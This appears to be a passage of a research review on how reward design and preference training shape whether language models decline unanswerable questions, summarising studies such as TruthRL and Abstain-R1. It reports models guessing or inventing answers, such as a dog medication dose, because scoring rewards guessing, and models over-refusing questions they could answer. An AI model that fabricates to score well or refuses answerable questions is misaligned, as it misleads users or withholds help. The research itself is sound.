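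The assumption that open-weight models receive less feedback may also be wrong. Meta gave its Llama 3.1 chat models several rounds of preference training, and Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot all have their own chatbot users. Open-weight models can also benefit from feedback given to competitors. For example, Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies and Tülu 3 on GPT-4o's judgements.

Companies rarely publish how many comparisons they train on, how heavily they weight user feedback, or what share of that feedback concerns unanswerable questions. Without those figures, nobody can check whether receiving more feedback even correlates with being better at declining such questions. Whether a model is proprietary is a poor proxy for its training, because the term describes how a company distributes the model.

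### A comparison that would isolate feedback

To isolate the effect, researchers would need several copies of one model that differ only in the feedback they receive. They could start from a model with SFT but no preference training, such as the released Tülu 3 checkpoint, and collect conversations in which users chose between two replies. Paid raters would then judge the same pairs. One copy would train on the users' choices, another on the raters', and a third on the same pairs with winners assigned at random. A fourth would receive no further training.

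The copy trained on random winners is needed because any further training can change a model's style and its readiness to apologise. If the copy trained on users' choices declined unanswerable questions better than the random copy, the improvement would come from the information in those choices. Comparing the users' copy with the one trained on raters' choices would show whether users teach something that raters don't. Researchers could also train one copy on a quarter of the feedback and another on half, since a real effect should usually grow with the amount of feedback.

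All copies should then answer the same matched pairs of questions under the same instructions. Researchers should score answers to questions with missing details separately from answers to questions with false premises, since user feedback may affect how models handle each type differently.

If feedback improved d′ by 0.16, the average gap between proprietary and open-weight models in AgentAbstain, such a test would need roughly 2,500 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. That is almost ten times as many pairs as AgentAbstain has. Researchers would also need to repeat each training run, because two runs on the same data can produce models that differ by chance.

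Companies could run a simpler version on models they already have. For example, OpenAI could train its April 2025 GPT-4o update with and without the thumbs reward and test both on matched pairs. This would measure what user feedback contributed to a widely used proprietary model.

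## Rewards designed to pay for declining at the right time

If chat models guess because guessing scores well, preference training and reinforcement learning should teach them to decline once declining scores better. Researchers have tested this by changing which replies the training rewards.

### When declining beats guessing

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

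p − k(1 − p).

This is more than the zero for declining only when

p > k / (1 + k).

With no penalty (*k* = 0), the threshold is 0, so a guess with any chance of being right beats declining. The threshold is 0.5 with *k* = 1 and 0.75 with *k* = 3. A model that is 60% sure of an answer would average 0.6 points by answering when *k* = 0, 0.2 when *k* = 1 and −0.6 when *k* = 3, so it should decline only when *k* = 3.

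For the dog owner's question, *p* is zero if the grader marks every definite dose as wrong. Any penalty then makes it better to ask for the dog's weight, but with *k* = 0 an invented dose is not penalized. However, the rule can't make the model detect that the weight is missing. A model that misses this and assigns a 90% probability to "100 milligrams" being correct will answer even when *k* = 3.

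### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic to explain why chat models keep guessing. In their account, the problem starts in base models, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They say later training with RLHF and DPO reduces some errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

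They attribute the remaining guessing to tests with *k* = 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit.

This argument depends on developers choosing their data, methods and finished models by benchmark scores, because a benchmark is not itself a training reward. OpenAI writes in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but mostly encourage guessing. The link is more direct in RLVR, where a program may apply the *k* = 0 rule to every practice answer. Song, Shi and Zhao trained models this way in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, and the models almost stopped declining to answer.

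Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. (Their 2025 paper pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four leading models from 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. It also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Each cell shows the score without this check, then with it.

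| Model | Scoring not stated, k = 0 | Scoring not stated, k = 1 | Scoring stated, k = 0 | Scoring stated, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

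When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the check lowered every model's accuracy (the *k* = 0 score). Judging by GPT-5's scores, its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of questions and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Most users would welcome that change, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

With the scoring stated, the check improved every score. At *k* = 0, though, the researchers used a different check, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined, so the gain there doesn't show that declining had stopped reducing accuracy.

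The models responded to the stated rule, but not enough. Claude Opus 4.5 got 46% of the questions right when the prompt set no penalty for wrong answers, up from 37%. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

This experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows how a scoring rule could change which methods developers adopt. They trained no models for it, so it doesn't show whether models trained under the rule would learn better judgement. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty in real prompts.

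### Preference pairs built on what a model knows

Unlike raters, researchers can check whether a model's answer was a guess by asking the same question many times. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B Chat each trivia question ten times and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right.

They then built preference pairs from the model's own replies, ranking a correct answer above "I don't know" when the model knew the answer, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer when it didn't.

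The cut-off is so strict that a question counts as unknown even if the model gets it right nine times out of ten. This makes sense only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least nine times the reward for a right one.

Cheng and colleagues compared SFT on the preferred replies with three methods that use the pairs: DPO, PPO, and a reward model that picks the best of ten replies. They tested all four on new trivia questions and real Google searches, which were not part of the training. "Handled well" is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly or declined when it didn't know.

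| Method | Trivia: unknown declined | Trivia: correct answers | Trivia: handled well | Searches: unknown declined | Searches: correct answers | Searches: handled well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 54% | 37% | 67% | 55% | 20% | 61% |
| SFT | 84% | 29% | 75% | 72% | 16% | 70% |
| DPO | 70% | 39% | 78% | 61% | 21% | 67% |
| PPO | 74% | 36% | 76% | 56% | 23% | 65% |
| Best of ten | 74% | 38% | 79% | 63% | 21% | 68% |

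SFT taught the model to decline most trivia questions it didn't know, but the model also declined 43% of the ones it knew. The preference methods recovered most of the lost correct answers, but the model then declined fewer of the unknown questions. Preference training corrected over-refusal here because half of the training taught the model that "I don't know" is the worse reply to a question it can answer.

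On the Google searches, SFT scored higher than all three preference methods. This ranking is weak evidence of better judgement, because the model didn't reliably know the answers to 75% of those questions. A model that declined every question would have handled 75% of them well, more than any method in the table.

The trained models also declined 93% to 98% of questions about invented entities, a kind of question they hadn't trained on. But the rate was 92% with a prompt alone, and the test had no answerable questions, so it couldn't measure how often the models declined needlessly.

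The training labels have to reflect which questions the model being trained can answer. When Cheng and colleagues used SFT to train Llama 2 on examples based on what Baichuan 2 could answer, the share of trivia questions Llama 2 answered correctly fell from 29% to 9%. A public dataset that teaches one model to decline questions it can't answer could therefore teach another to decline questions it can.

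### Ordinary RLHF against knowledge feedback

*Rejection Improves Reliability*, also from 2024, has the most direct comparison between ordinary human preferences and preferences about knowledge. The researchers started from the same Llama 2 7B Chat model and trained two reward models. They trained the first only on public datasets of helpfulness comparisons, and the second on those comparisons and then on pairs built around the chat model's knowledge. They call the second approach reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback.

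Their pairs differ from those of Cheng and colleagues when the model is sometimes right. If all sampled answers are right, answering ranks above declining, and if none is right, declining ranks above a wrong answer. If only some are right, a right answer ranks above a wrong one and declining doesn't appear in the pair, so these pairs don't train the model to decline questions it can sometimes answer.

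The researchers then used PPO to train one chat model with each reward model, on the same prompts. The table shows the percentages of correct, declined and wrong replies. Llama 2 appears twice because its default instructions, which urge caution, make a large difference.

| Model | Arithmetic: correct / declined / wrong | School maths problems | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no instructions | 36 / 5 / 59 | 25 / 2 / 74 | 59 / 2 / 39 |
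| Llama 2, cautious instructions | 24 / 45 / 31 | 10 / 54 / 36 | 42 / 21 / 36 |
| RLHF on helpfulness | 27 / 32 / 41 | 17 / 26 / 57 | 52 / 12 / 37 |
| Knowledge feedback | 32 / 56 / 12 | 17 / 43 / 40 | 50 / 32 / 18 |

Knowledge feedback gave far fewer wrong answers than ordinary RLHF on all three tests, and about as many right answers or more. The algorithm and prompts were the same, so the difference comes from which answers the reward model had learned to score highly. Knowledge feedback still scored 4 to 9 points lower on correct answers than Llama 2 without instructions.

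The effect of ordinary RLHF alone is harder to determine. The RLHF model declined less often than Llama 2 did when given cautious instructions, but more often than Llama 2 did without them. Also, Meta had already trained Llama 2 Chat with RLHF, so this baseline measures the effect of a further round.

Training with knowledge feedback transferred to the school problems better than SFT did. After SFT on arithmetic alone, the model declined 80% of the school problems and got 5% right. The model trained with knowledge feedback declined 43% and got 17% right, though its training had included prompts from the school problems, without their answers.

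### Paying for the missing detail

Most of these questions have answers that the model may not know. *Abstain-R1*, from April 2026, is about questions that nobody could answer as written, such as a request for *x*² + *y* in a problem that never defines *y*. It rewards the model for declining and for naming what is missing.

The researchers began with Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, a small open-weight model. They first used SFT on about 4,600 examples adapted from AbstentionBench, with reasoning and replies written by DeepSeek-V3. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

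| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", naming what is missing | −1 | 1 |

This reward is designed to teach the model to recognise flawed questions, but it discourages the model from admitting gaps in its own knowledge. If a question is answerable but too hard for the model, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point, so the model scores better by guessing.

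The penalty also raises how sure the model must be that a question is unanswerable before declining has a higher expected reward than answering. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly if the question is answerable, and would certainly name the missing detail if it isn't. It should then decline only when it is more than 60% sure that the question is unanswerable. Without the penalty, being 34% sure would be enough.

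The researchers tested the model on about 2,900 questions, mostly from the same sources as its training examples. The table adds *d′*, calculated from the two decline rates.

| Model | Unanswerable declined | Missing detail named | Answerable declined | Answerable correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9% | 1% | 19% | 49% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B with five worked examples | 59% | 44% | 23% | 50% | 1.0 |
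| After SFT | 52% | 37% | 17% | 55% | 1.0 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68% | 55% | 20% | 57% | 1.3 |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for needless declines | 82% | 64% | 36% | 46% | 1.3 |
| Abstain-R1, no reward for naming the detail | 65% | 50% | 17% | 56% | 1.3 |
| Abstain-R1, no SFT | 65% | 9% | 13% | 53% | 1.5 |
| Abstain-R1, no unanswerable training questions | 4% | 3% | 1% | 68% | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 47% | 9% | 79% | 1.4 |

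The full training raised the decline rate on unanswerable questions from 9% to 68%, while needless declines rose by less than two points. The model became better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but prompting the original model produced much of the same gain. Five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable, raised its *d′* for this distinction to 1.0. The test counts a reply as a decline only if "I don't know" appears in a box, so the examples may have helped partly by teaching the model that format.

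Abstain-R1 declined more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, but it also declined more answerable ones. The two models were therefore about equally good at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

Removing the penalty for needless declines left *d′* unchanged. The model declined more answerable and unanswerable questions alike, and its accuracy on the answerable ones fell by 11 points. Halving the penalty gave almost the same accuracy as the full penalty, so the effect isn't proportional to the penalty's size.

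The model learned to name the missing detail mainly from SFT. Removing the reward for naming it lowered the success rate by only five points, but removing SFT lowered it from 55% to 9%. An answer counted as a success if another language model judged that it matched an explanation written by DeepSeek-V3. The SFT examples also came from DeepSeek-V3, so the model could have gained some of its advantage by learning how DeepSeek-V3 explains such flaws.

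The model trained without unanswerable questions was the most accurate on answerable ones, but it almost never declined. The method therefore depends on labelled unanswerable questions, and training on them somewhat reduces accuracy on answerable ones.

Transfer was weaker. On Abstain-QA, a held-out multiple-choice benchmark, declines rose from 30% to 40% on unanswerable questions and from 15% to 17% on answerable ones, which raises *d′* from about 0.5 to 0.7. On SelfAware's unanswerable questions, declines rose from 82% to 91%, but the researchers didn't report declines on its answerable ones.

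### A penalty for being wrong

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the simple scoring rule with *k* = 1, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The paper compared this with a two-valued reward that gives −1 to every reply that isn't correct, including declines.

Like Abstain-R1, TruthRL uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the group contains only wrong answers and declines, the two-valued reward gives all of them −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer declining to answering wrongly. With TruthRL's reward, a decline scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. This trains the model to decline when its chance of being right is below 50%, which matches the formula's threshold.

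Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages to consult, and tested it on CRAG and three other question sets. The table shows averages over all four sets, with retrieved documents available to the model.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| Knowledge feedback | 37.0% | 35.4% | 27.6% |
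| DPO, one round | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| DPO, three further rounds | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The model trained with the two-valued reward gave the most correct answers and almost never declined. TruthRL's share of correct answers was 8 percentage points lower, and its share of wrong answers was 29 points lower. If both models had otherwise given the same answers, TruthRL would have declined 15% of the questions the other model got right and 61% of those it got wrong, so it was not declining at random.

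The DPO runs used pairs like those of Cheng and colleagues, in which "I don't know" was the preferred response when all 256 sampled answers were wrong. Building new pairs after each round helped until the fourth additional round, when wrong answers rose again to 42.8%. Fixed pairs reflect what the model knew when the researchers built them, and training may change what it knows.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. A reward of 0.5 has the same threshold as *k* = 3, and a reward of −0.5 the same threshold as *k* = 1/3. These results are for CRAG alone:

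| Equivalent k | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising *k* from 1 to 3 removed 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones, so about 63% of the removed answers were correct. That is between the two thresholds, as the rule predicts. When *k* rose from 1/3 to 1, only about 13% of the removed answers were correct. A model that followed the rule exactly would already have declined most of those questions at *k* = 1/3.

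The reward works only if the checker is accurate. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that marked the answers with a simple rule-based program, the trained model declined about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. A program that rejects correct answers because of their wording makes answering look riskier than it is. Such errors may help explain why a similar reward did poorly in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, where rules decided which replies were right. With that reward, 32% of arithmetic answers were still wrong, about as many as with the cautious instructions.

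After TruthRL training, the model declined 2.7% of school mathematics problems, which were outside its training domain, and answered 84.6% correctly, slightly more than before training. Another model, trained with SFT to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed, declined 91% of the same problems.

Wei and colleagues discuss three other recent methods that reward accurate confidence instead. One of them, RLCR, gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness. The model scores highest by stating its true chance of being right, but it gains nothing by declining. Its best reply to the dog owner could be an invented dose with a stated confidence of 0%. PPO-M and PPO-C also change the confidence a model states but don't reward it for declining.

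### Human preferences and automatic checks

None of these successes shows that ordinary human feedback teaches models to decline well, because automatic checks supplied the lessons about declining.

| Method | What decides whether declining is better | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Matching ten sampled answers to a reference | Reference answers |
| Knowledge feedback | A calculator, or agreement between sampled answers | Reference answers for some questions |
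| Abstain-R1 | A label on each question | Unanswerable questions and what each one lacks |
| TruthRL | A language model comparing replies with a reference | Reference answers |

Ordinary human preferences appear only in the RLHF baselines, and Wei and colleagues don't describe how they trained theirs. The clearest evidence is therefore a test of the reward models in *Rejection Improves Reliability*. The reward model trained only on helpfulness scored declining above answering 27% of the time on school problems that Llama 2 couldn't solve, and 5% of the time on those it could. Its scores partly distinguished the two kinds of problem (a *d′* of about 1.0), but it usually scored an answer higher than declining even when the answer was wrong.

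Adding the knowledge pairs raised those rates to 65% and 29%, for a *d′* of about 0.9. The reward model preferred declining more often but was no better at distinguishing when declining was correct. On arithmetic, where a calculator supplied the labels, *d′* rose from about 0.6 to 2.2. The labels for the school problems came from agreement between the model's own answers, which is a less reliable sign of whether it can answer correctly.

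Agreement would be even less reliable for the dog owner's question. A model that always assumes a 20-kilogram dog would answer "100 milligrams" every time, so the method would label the question as one the model can answer. Training would then favour the invented dose over asking for the weight. A reference answer helps only if its writer noticed that the weight was missing.
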